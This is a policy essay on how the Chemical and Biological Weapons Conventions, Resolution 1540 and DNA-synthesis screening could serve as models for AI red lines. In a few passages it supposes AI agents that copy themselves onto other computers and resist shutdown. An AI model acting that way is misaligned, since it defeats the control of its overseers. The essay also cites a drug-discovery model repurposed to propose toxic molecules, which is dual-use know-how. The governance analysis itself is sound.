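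The permanent members might still accept a resolution against the use of AI by terrorists or criminals, since even deeply divided governments can agree that terrorists should not have weapons of mass destruction. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted unanimously, under Russia's presidency, to extend the 1540 Committee's mandate. A resolution on AI would add little on mass-casualty weapons, because paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit private actors from developing them, with or without AI. It also would not affect the ordinary business of frontier developers.

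The Security Council is unlikely to adopt a resolution that binds frontier developers unless there is a disaster. After one, it could act quickly, as it did in adopting Resolution 1373 after the September 11 attacks. If such a resolution ever comes, the United States and China will probably have first agreed on a narrow prohibition and some way of checking on each other, and will then use the Council to impose the prohibition on everyone else.

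## The Chemical Weapons Convention: national laws, company declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than Resolution 1540 in dealing with private actors. States began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It has 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them. Like the resolution, the Convention requires governments to outlaw private weapons-making. Under the Convention, ordinary chemical companies must also tell their governments what they produce and open their plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

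### From the treaty to the company

Under Article I, a state may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and firms anywhere under its jurisdiction from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do, and to make violations a crime. The state must apply this criminal law to its citizens abroad, so that a chemist cannot avoid prosecution by working in a country without such a law. It must also set up a national authority, which deals with the OPCW and, in most countries, collects the information from companies.

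Article VII requires each state to prohibit its residents from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do, without listing private offences separately. The drafters of an AI treaty could borrow that rule in a single sentence. The rule works well because the Convention bans chemical weapons for governments too. Resolution 1540 does not cover a government's own weapons contractors, but under the Convention no government can lawfully hire a contractor to make chemical weapons. An AI red line that exempted armed forces would lose this advantage.

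The Convention's duty to punish conduct abroad covers only natural persons, not companies. States may go further, as Britain has with its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies abroad to both British nationals and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. An AI treaty would need to cover companies from the start, because a developer can rent a data centre in another country far more easily than a chemical firm can build a plant there.

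A secret laboratory does not automatically put its host state in breach. Passing the laws is an obligation of result, but Article VII also requires a state not to "permit" forbidden activity in places it controls, and Article VI requires it to adopt "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals in lawful use. These two duties are closer to due diligence than to a guarantee that nobody will make nerve gas.

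### A weapon defined by its purpose

The negotiators did not just ban a list of poisons, because chemists can always make one that is not on the list, and many poisons have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

Article II therefore defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose, a method known as the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks may keep a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify ten tonnes. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but that chlorine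 becomes a chemical weapon if someone fills a cylinder with it to drop on a town.

In 2026 the criterion was applied to a toxin that is not on any of the Convention's lists, without an amendment to the treaty. On 14 February the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this in March in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

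At the time of the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, these nerve agents were not on the convention's lists either, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added them to the most restricted list with effect from 2020, which brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

The criterion's weakness is that it depends on intention, which an inspector cannot see by examining a chemical. The condition about types and quantities helps because it lets a prosecutor or inspector argue from physical facts, but it helps less with a small amount of a chemical that has many uses.

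For AI, a similar definition would suit red lines on uses. A treaty could prohibit any model developed or adapted to design nerve agents, without specifying its size or architecture, so the rule would still apply after the technology changed. The definition would suit red lines on behaviour much less well, because the danger there comes from what a system can do, whatever its developer's purpose. A developer with the lawful aim of building a useful assistant may still produce a system that copies itself onto other computers. Quantity also has no obvious counterpart in AI, since a single copy of a model can be used either for medical care or for poisoning people.

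### What companies must declare

The purpose test determines what is illegal, but it does not help in choosing which factories to inspect, because almost every chemical plant contains something toxic. Article VI therefore bases that choice on three lists, called schedules, and on annual tonnages.

Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, such as sarin and sulphur mustard, that have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 contains those that industry produces in bulk, including phosgene. The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", which include most carbon compounds. These products are mostly harmless, but some of the plants could switch to making weapons.

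| Chemicals | A site must declare above (per year) | Routine inspections begin above (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes; any production for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

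A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

The thresholds exempt small users and focus oversight on sites that could produce a militarily useful amount. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to the danger a chemical plant poses because the plant cannot divert more than it makes. The number of models a developer produces is not a comparable guide, so AI regulators would have to find another measure that works as well as tonnage.

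Companies send their figures to the national authority, which forwards them to the OPCW. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers reported that declarations from the roughly 90 states that submit them range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, and some send handwritten documents. Staff have to enter all such data by hand. The group found that the OPCW therefore lacks the structured data it needs to spot anomalies, such as one country's declared exports failing to match another's declared imports. An AI treaty that relied on company reports would benefit from settling the file format before the first reports were due.

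### Two hundred inspections a year

OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the declared sites. The host government gets at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant or one making unlisted chemicals. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may stay up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant, but normally only one day at the others. To protect trade secrets, the company can negotiate over how much the inspectors see.

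OPCW inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the Director-General's March statement. They went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 facilities and 130 plants that make unlisted chemicals. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Britain supported "restoring" the number to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But the Director-General warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent his staff from completing even the 2026 plan. Late payments by member states also forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

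Governments have declared several thousand plants, so inspectors do not visit most of them in a given year. Routine inspections test whether declarations are accurate, but they are poorly suited to finding a hidden laboratory because inspectors choose from declared sites. If a party suspects cheating, Article IX allows it to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. No government is known to have demanded one. The evidence would have to be strong enough to justify a public accusation, and the accused state might respond in kind.

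### Britain in 2025

Britain takes the system seriously. Its national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The Act, rather than the Convention itself, legally obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors.

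Organisations in Britain enter their figures in a secure online database. In 2025 one organisation submitted a full declaration of past activity for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. Organisations also report amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals too small for a full declaration, which the British authority reports to the OPCW as national totals. Britain sets no minimum for these amounts, and 253 organisations reported them. The authority sent the declarations for 2024 to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, about two weeks before the deadline.

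The inspectors made five visits, which left no issues unresolved. Three were to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and the inspectors took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were to the defence laboratory at Porton Down, one to inspect its small stock of Schedule 1 chemicals and one to inspect the site where it stores and destroys old chemical weapons.

Anyone in Britain who makes, keeps or uses a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a licence, even for amounts too small to declare internationally. In 2025, eleven organisations received licences for medical, pharmaceutical or research work, and only two were allowed to produce the chemicals.

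From 2021 to 2025 Britain received 16 inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals, while about 70 organisations a year declared such production. If the inspections were spread evenly, each organisation would receive one roughly every 22 years. A company that wanted to cheat might accept that risk, although it would also have to worry about employees, competitors and its own government. The same rate would give much less assurance about frontier AI developers, whose most important activities can change within months. But there are few enough of these developers that inspectors could visit each one every year.

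### How many states have passed the laws

The OPCW reports more openly on its members' laws than the 1540 Committee does. Since 2013 it has classified members by whether their laws cover seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no declarable chemical industry. The law must define the Convention's terms, control toxic chemicals and their trade, prohibit the forbidden activities, set penalties, apply those penalties abroad, allow for detailed regulations and establish a national authority. The OPCW publishes each country's result.

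As of 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Of these, 130 had laws covering all seven measures and 36 had laws covering some. The other 27 parties had either passed no law or not reported one to the OPCW. All but one of the 193 had designated a national authority, which takes much less effort than passing a law.

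In October 2003, when the parties to the convention adopted an action plan on national laws, only about a third reported legislation covering all the key areas. By 2025 the share was 67 per cent. The comparison is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013 and membership grew, but the share clearly rose. The plan gave governments a deadline and offered legal help, and OPCW staff still review draft bills and lobby legislators. In a note on its anti-terrorism work, the OPCW (2026) reported that it also cooperates with the experts on Resolution 1540, since the resolution's legal duties overlap with the convention's.

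Progress has since slowed. A year earlier the OPCW (2024) had counted 164 parties with laws and 128 with complete ones, so each total rose by two. At that pace the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years to pass complete laws. Only nine of the 27 parties without any laws answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025. Many of these countries probably have little chemical industry and see no urgency, but a trafficker arrested in a small country without a law could more easily escape prosecution.

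States report these figures themselves, and some have reported weaker laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. Like the 1540 Committee's matrix, the figures cover laws on paper, not their enforcement. The Convention allows the parties to restrict a member's rights. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons and its false declarations, but they have never restricted a state's rights merely for failing to pass a law.

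### Aum Shinrikyo and the law Japan did not have

The best-known private chemical weapons programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara. The Tokyo metropolitan government registered it as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax advantages and made the authorities wary of interfering. The group recruited science graduates, bought chemicals through companies it controlled and made the nerve agent sarin at a compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

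Japan had signed the Convention in 1993 but had not yet ratified it, and the treaty was not yet in force for any country. No Japanese law specifically prohibited making or possessing sarin. Preparing to commit murder was a crime, but to charge anyone with it, the police had to connect the chemistry with a plan to kill. Neighbours of the compound had complained of foul smells in the summer of 1994, and later that year police scientists found residues of sarin in soil nearby. The police eventually arranged a large raid for 22 March 1995, using warrants that concerned a kidnapping. The sect expected the raid and attacked the subway two days before it.

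Within five weeks of the attack, Japan enacted two statutes. One banned chemical weapons and regulated the listed chemicals, as the Convention required. The other set penalties for sarin and similar substances of up to seven years in prison for making or possessing them, and up to life for releasing them and endangering the public. Japan ratified the Convention in September 1995, and in October a Tokyo court ordered Aum's religious corporation to be dissolved.

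Japan did not need the new laws to convict Asahara and his leading followers of murder, and it executed thirteen of them in 2018. But the police had lacked a crime they could investigate before anyone died. Under the 1995 laws, sarin residue outside a private compound would have been strong grounds for a search. The police might still have been slow to use those laws, since they were cautious about religious groups and at first treated a Matsumoto resident as their main suspect for the attack there.

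International inspections would probably have done little to stop Aum. It would not have declared its laboratory, so the laboratory would not have been among the sites from which inspectors choose. Its suppliers would have had to declare production of some of the ingredients, but the Convention does not make them report the names of domestic customers. A small group that secretly trains a prohibited AI model would present the same problem. The state would need an offence that covers the training itself, and it would need suppliers, here cloud companies, to know their customers and report suspicious ones.

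### Bond v. United States: how far down does the law reach?

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court faced the opposite problem, a weapons law that seemed to cover too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the powder almost every time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. The local police showed little interest, but federal postal inspectors investigated because a mailbox was involved, and they filmed Bond.

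Federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act copies the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon. On a literal reading she was guilty, because she had used toxic chemicals for a non-peaceful purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said that under the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be a federal criminal. American states handle most ordinary crime, and the majority held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a statute to upset that division. It found nothing in this Act to show that Congress meant to cover a local assault. Pennsylvania could prosecute Bond under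 its own laws. The Convention lets each country carry out Article VII "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which made the narrower reading easier to defend.

The other three justices disagreed with that reasoning. Antonin Scalia thought the Act plainly covered Bond and was therefore unconstitutional, because a treaty could not give Congress a power over local crime that it otherwise lacked. The majority avoided this question, so it did not overturn *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Court allowed Congress to implement a treaty on migratory birds even if it could not have passed the same law without one.

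The decision left the Act usable. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Jeff Levenderis, an Ohio man who had made ricin, a poison capable of killing many people. But the earlier decision shows the risk of defining forbidden AI by its purpose and then copying that definition into national law. A ban on using AI "to cause harm" would cover a teenager who uses a chatbot to write a cruel message. Courts will tend to narrow such a law, perhaps in a way that also helps a more dangerous defendant. Legislators could avoid some of this by stating how serious the harm must be. In federal countries, they would also have to make clear that the law applies to individuals acting within a single province or state.

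### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

The chemical industry helped to develop the convention, although industries do not usually lobby for international inspectors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, worked with the negotiators from the 1980s onwards, and companies in several countries opened plants for trial inspections. Industry representatives joined governments at a 1989 conference in Canberra and publicly backed a ban.

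The companies had little to lose from the prohibition itself. They did not sell nerve gas, and very few depended on Schedule 1 chemicals. They also had a reputation to protect after the 1984 disaster at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal and revelations that Western firms had supplied the chemical weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya. Taking part early meant they could influence the details. The final text has thresholds that spare small users, limits on the length of inspections and an annex on protecting confidential information.

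Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Convention. It restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, and from April 2000 it prohibited trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them. While the US Senate hesitated over ratification, the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States remained outside. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The administration and several senior military figures also campaigned for ratification, but industry's support made it hard for opponents to argue that the treaty would ruin American business.

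AI companies share some of these motives. They also depend on public trust and would prefer one set of rules to dozens. Nine of them signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026. A company that already avoids a dangerous practice might welcome a treaty that stops its competitors from profiting by the practice.

But a red line could cost an AI developer much more than the Convention cost a chemical firm. Customers want AI agents that can work for days without supervision, obtain computing power and repair their own faults. An agent with these abilities is close to one that can copy itself and resist shutdown, so a company's support for a red line would depend on exactly what it prohibited. Inspections would also be riskier for an AI developer than for a chemical firm, because a thief who obtained a model's weights would have the product itself, while a visitor who sees a reactor and its production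 records still has to build a plant.

No AI treaty yet restricts trade with companies in non-member countries. Governments could do so by reserving advanced chips, cloud services or access to their markets for companies in countries that join. The chemical example suggests this would help, particularly with companies that consider the prohibition harmless but the paperwork a nuisance, though it would not persuade a company that expects the forbidden system to be its most valuable product.

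### The OPCW's AI report

The OPCW has considered AI companies directly, but only in relation to chemistry. Its working group on AI had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. When the group published its report in March 2026, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted it and the Director-General had not yet endorsed it.

The group worried that AI reduces the need for practical experience, which has always been one of the main obstacles to making chemical weapons. Software can now suggest ways to make a molecule, and some suppliers offer it with little or no check on the user. In a 2022 experiment that the group cites, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxicity. It generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including relatives of known warfare agents. Such molecules would fall under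 the general purpose criterion as soon as someone intended them as weapons, but most would not be on any schedule, so companies would not have to declare them. The group also warned that AI could propose unlisted ingredients, allowing users to get around the schedules.

Remote "cloud laboratories" could make detection even harder. Customers send instructions over the internet, and robots at the company's site carry out the experiments. A study by RAND, an American research institute, found 15 organisations offering such services. A customer may never buy a suspicious chemical or own equipment, which leaves the authorities with only some of the usual evidence. The laboratory's own records of who ordered what would then be the best evidence.

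Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for instance to digitise those handwritten declarations. For companies, it suggests that the OPCW keep a list of vendors of chemical-design software, "attempt to raise awareness" among them, and build partnerships with AI developers and scientific publishers. It also wants a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries. The safeguards it discusses for vendors include checking users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. All of these would be voluntary. The group did not address political questions, and its presentation of the findings, the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the assessment as purely scientific and technical.

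Some people in the industry are willing to help. Some members of the working group came from the technology and chemical industries, according to the OPCW. People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that a Chinese vice minister, Xie Yuansheng, offered to work with other countries on "AI public goods" for the prohibition of chemical weapons at a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026. Neither his offer nor the industry's participation in the working group places any obligation on companies.

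The OPCW cannot compel an AI company because it acts through its member states and its powers concern chemicals. Its inspectors can enter a factory because the government has accepted the inspection and domestic law makes the owner cooperate. The declaration rules apply to sites that handle chemicals above certain amounts, so a company that only writes software has nothing to declare, however much information about nerve agents its model can provide. Even when chemical weapons use is suspected, the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, often has to wait for governments to act. Referring to allegations from Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Executive Council in March that the Secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative".

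The parties could amend the Convention to cover AI models, but any party, including one with a large AI industry, could block the change by voting against it at the amendment conference.

National governments can act without an amendment. The Convention forbids states to assist anyone in making chemical weapons, and Article VII already requires them to apply the same prohibition to companies. A developer that knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent could therefore face prosecution in any country that has implemented the Convention properly. Liability is less clear for a developer that was careless about who used its model and had no particular customer in mind. It would depend on how each country's criminal law treats knowledge and recklessness, for which the Convention sets no common standard.

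## The Biological Weapons Convention: national laws without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) constrains private actors even less than the chemical treaty does. It has no inspectors, no company declarations and no organisation like the OPCW. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Kiribati became its 189th party in May 2025, according to Trust & Verify (2025), the newsletter of VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft laws to carry out treaties. The Convention's effect on a private laboratory depends almost entirely on its one-sentence Article IV and on how each government interprets and applies it.

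### What Article IV requires

Article IV obliges each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, acquisition or storage of biological weapons. The duty covers a state's territory and anything under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere, and each state carries it out through its own constitutional processes. Richard Guthrie's *National implementation at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) points out that the treaty is between states, not governments, so its provisions apply to all activities inside a country, including those that no government owns or runs. Article III also forbids states to help anyone else acquire such weapons.

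Like the chemical treaty, the BWC defines what it bans by purpose, so it covers a newly engineered virus without an amendment. But Article IV is much vaguer than the chemical treaty's Article VII. It does not mention criminal penalties or a national authority, and it does not require states to prosecute their citizens for acts abroad. A government could argue that its ordinary laws on murder and dangerous substances are all that is "necessary".

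The ICJ read "prevent" in the Genocide Convention as a duty to use all means reasonably available, which a state can satisfy even if genocide occurs. Article IV's duty to prevent private weapons probably works the same way. The duty to prohibit them is stricter, and a state that still has no prohibition decades after joining has not met it.

No international body has the job of pointing this out. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the parties themselves are responsible for compliance, and that each has used its own resources to judge the others. A party with suspicions can request consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States supported military biological work in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.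 No state is known to have complained to the Council merely because another had failed to pass a law.

### Why there are no inspectors

The negotiators of the early 1970s left out inspections, partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because the United States saw little military value in biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, running much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares arms agreements for AI policymakers, notes that defectors exposed the programme. An AI treaty that monitored only government laboratories would encourage states to disguise prohibited work as civilian work in the same way.

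Biology is also difficult to inspect. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the amount of material that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), this works badly for living organisms because they reproduce and die. It would also work badly for AI models, since a developer can copy one without using up the original.

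Governments tried to add inspections. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures, some on site and some from a distance, and negotiators spent the following years on a binding protocol. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The George W. Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk.

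American drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits. They had more to fear from these visits than most chemical companies did, because a biotechnology firm's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or a production method. AI developers resemble them in this respect. Wasil and colleagues expect the amount of transparency that states accept in an AI agreement to depend on how serious those states think the risk is.

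The lack of inspections also weakens national laws. Regular inspections give a government a reason to keep accurate records and maintain its own controls. Without them, CBW Events notes, it has less incentive to be rigorous at home.

### A small unit and a yearly form

In 2006 the parties created an Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It started with three staff, and the parties added a post in 2022. The OPCW, by comparison, employs about 500 people. The Convention's annual budget is roughly $2 million. The unit organises meetings, runs workshops and helps governments that want to improve their laws. Its chief, Feakes (2022), reported that it had answered all three requests for help that the 1540 Committee had passed on since 2021, which came from Botswana, Colombia and Sierra Leone.

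The unit also collects the confidence-building measures, a set of forms that the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange every year. Governments report on high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and relevant laws. They submitted 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 117 by 9 December 2025, according to CBW Events. The 2025 figure was the sixth annual record in a row, but 72 of the 189 parties had still sent nothing.

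Governments disagree about whether they must submit the forms. The forms are usually described as "politically binding", which some governments read as an obligation to take part and others read as voluntary. At the August 2025 talks, several delegations suggested making the forms compulsory. Bhutan replied that small states mostly lacked the staff to complete them rather than the will, and others agreed.

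More returns would not establish who is complying, because the forms were not designed to test compliance. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) also describes doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. The forms' main benefit for controlling private actors may be domestic, since the health, agriculture, defence and science ministries have to talk to one another to complete a return and may find a laboratory that none of them had been monitoring.

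### Fifteen years to an American offence

Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before it ratified the Convention. The United States ratified in 1975 and so became bound to prohibit private biological weapons. It had no criminal statute written for that purpose until May 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989.

The new Act set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for anyone who knowingly developed, acquired or possessed a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". Early in 1995 a jury convicted two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota of possessing ricin, because prosecutors could show that the men wanted it as a weapon.

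A harder case came later that year, when Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier in Maryland. He falsely claimed to represent a laboratory. When he telephoned to ask why the order was taking so long, his manner worried a member of staff, who contacted the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The police found the unopened vials in his car.

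Harris said he was researching defences against a biological attack. Possessing plague bacteria was not in itself a crime, and prosecutors could not easily prove that he intended to use them as a weapon. They charged him with fraud over the false statements in his order. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation. If he had told the truth about himself and found a willing supplier, he might have committed no offence.

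Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC and document each shipment. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and did not ship it still had no duty to tell anyone.

That gap lasted until the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research, protection or another peaceful purpose could not reasonably justify. This test is close to the Convention's definition, and it meant prosecutors no longer had to prove a plan to attack someone. A 2002 act required anyone possessing a listed agent to register, and introduced FBI security checks on people with access.

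These rules would have caught Harris but might not have stopped the letters. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory whose job gave him legitimate access to the bacteria. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

Governments writing an AI prohibition into law would face the same choice between an offence of intention and an offence of possession. If a country bans the modification of models only "for use as a weapon", its prosecutors will have the same problem that prosecutors had with Harris whenever someone claims to be doing research. A possession offence is easier to prove, but it depends on an agreed list of dangerous items, and governments have no such list for AI models.

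### How many states have laws

The parties have no equivalent of the OPCW's annual classification, so no official count exists of states whose laws fully carry out the BWC. VERTIC and UNIDIR have compiled a database of national measures that helps officials draft laws, but the parties have not authorised anyone to grade those measures. The nearest official figure, from the matrices on Resolution 1540, counts measures rather than states. In 2022 the matrices recorded only 50 per cent of the possible measures for biological weapons, the lowest share of the three weapon types.

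De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over the 18 years after the Security Council adopted the resolution. The timing suggests that the Council's order did more to produce such laws than Article IV had in three decades. But the anthrax letters and the attacks of September 2001 had also recently made legislators more willing to pass laws against terrorism.

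### Mail-order DNA

Laws written for stored organisms do not always cover DNA made to order. Many companies manufacture DNA from a sequence that the customer sends as a file. Researchers use the service for vaccines, crops and basic biology, and nearly all orders are harmless. But in 2002 American scientists announced that they had made infectious poliovirus using mail-order DNA, and in 2006 a British newspaper had a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. Most governments at the time did not regulate the companies that sold DNA.

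The gene synthesis trade is the closest parallel in biology to AI development outside the largest companies. It has many suppliers in many countries, and a cancer laboratory or a criminal could use the same product. The industry introduced the first controls. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check each customer's identity and compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Trained staff review any match before the company decides whether to fill the order. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and a broader version in 2023.

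The consortium estimates that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is not the same as their share of suppliers or orders. The figure is also a poor measure of safety, because a person who wants dangerous DNA needs only one supplier willing to provide it.

Honest customers also have a reason to choose a company that does not screen. Screening requires software, paperwork and skilled staff, and it can delay an order for days. The supplier pays for it while everyone benefits, and as DNA becomes cheaper, the cost of screening makes up a larger share of the price. A careful company can therefore lose business to a careless one. Non-profit groups have reduced this disadvantage by offering free screening software, although someone still has to examine the matches and telephone the customer.

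Governments have been moving from guidance towards obligation, unevenly:

- In the United States, a framework issued in 2024 used the government's power as a funder. Researchers with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that declared that they screened, starting in late April 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for real enforcement in place of suppliers' own declarations. At the start of 2026 no federal statute yet obliged a company to screen, though two senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would.
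- Britain published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It is voluntary and carries no penalties.
- The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty for sales in the EU. The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on a text.

The American method needs no new power over suppliers. A condition in a research grant makes careful suppliers more attractive to a large group of customers, including those who would otherwise choose the cheapest. A government could do the same for AI by requiring recipients of public research funding, or its own departments, to rent computing power only from providers that check their customers. But the method does not affect people who never apply for a grant, and a president can withdraw it unilaterally.

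The comparison with AI has limits. Every order for DNA goes through a supplier who can refuse it, so the better counterpart is a cloud company that rents out chips or a developer that runs a model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer needs a supplier's consent. DNA suppliers can also look for the catalogued genomes of known pathogens, while a cloud provider examining a customer's training run has no comparable catalogue.

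The AI Action Plan treated DNA screening as a defence against the misuse of AI. A model may give someone dangerous biological advice, but that person still needs physical material, and governments can regulate its sale without deciding what obligations AI companies have. This approach works for biology and chemistry, but not for an AI system that copies itself across the internet, because the system can do that without buying anything a supplier could screen.

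### The talks on strengthening the Convention

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with 60 days of substantive discussion over four years. Its last five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also reminded delegates that the Convention has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance.

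The draft report before them would create a scientific advisory body, a scheme for technical cooperation, and a group on compliance and verification. The group would be open to all parties and could meet for 20 days a year. The support unit put its initial cost at about $600,000 a year, close to a third of the Convention's present budget. The group, which would have no inspection powers, would discuss which measures might work, including "possible legally-binding measures". The experts of 1993 began with roughly the same task.

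CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the parties agreed that such a group should exist, but they had not agreed on what it should examine. The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. That would have left out Article IV, so even a successful verification system might never have checked whether a state controls its private laboratories. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include other prohibitions, and some wanted Article X, on sharing technology for peaceful purposes. In August negotiators settled most of the list of topics with wording based on Article I.

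Russia and Iran have caused most of the delay. In late 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that could have approved the scientific and cooperation bodies in 2025. Its objections to the role of observers have also reduced the annual meetings to formalities since 2023. The official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records that the meeting could not adopt its programme of work. Iran used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 conferences, and it insists that the parties treat all topics equally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the two countries' ministers met a week before the August 2026 session and promised to cooperate more fully on the Convention.

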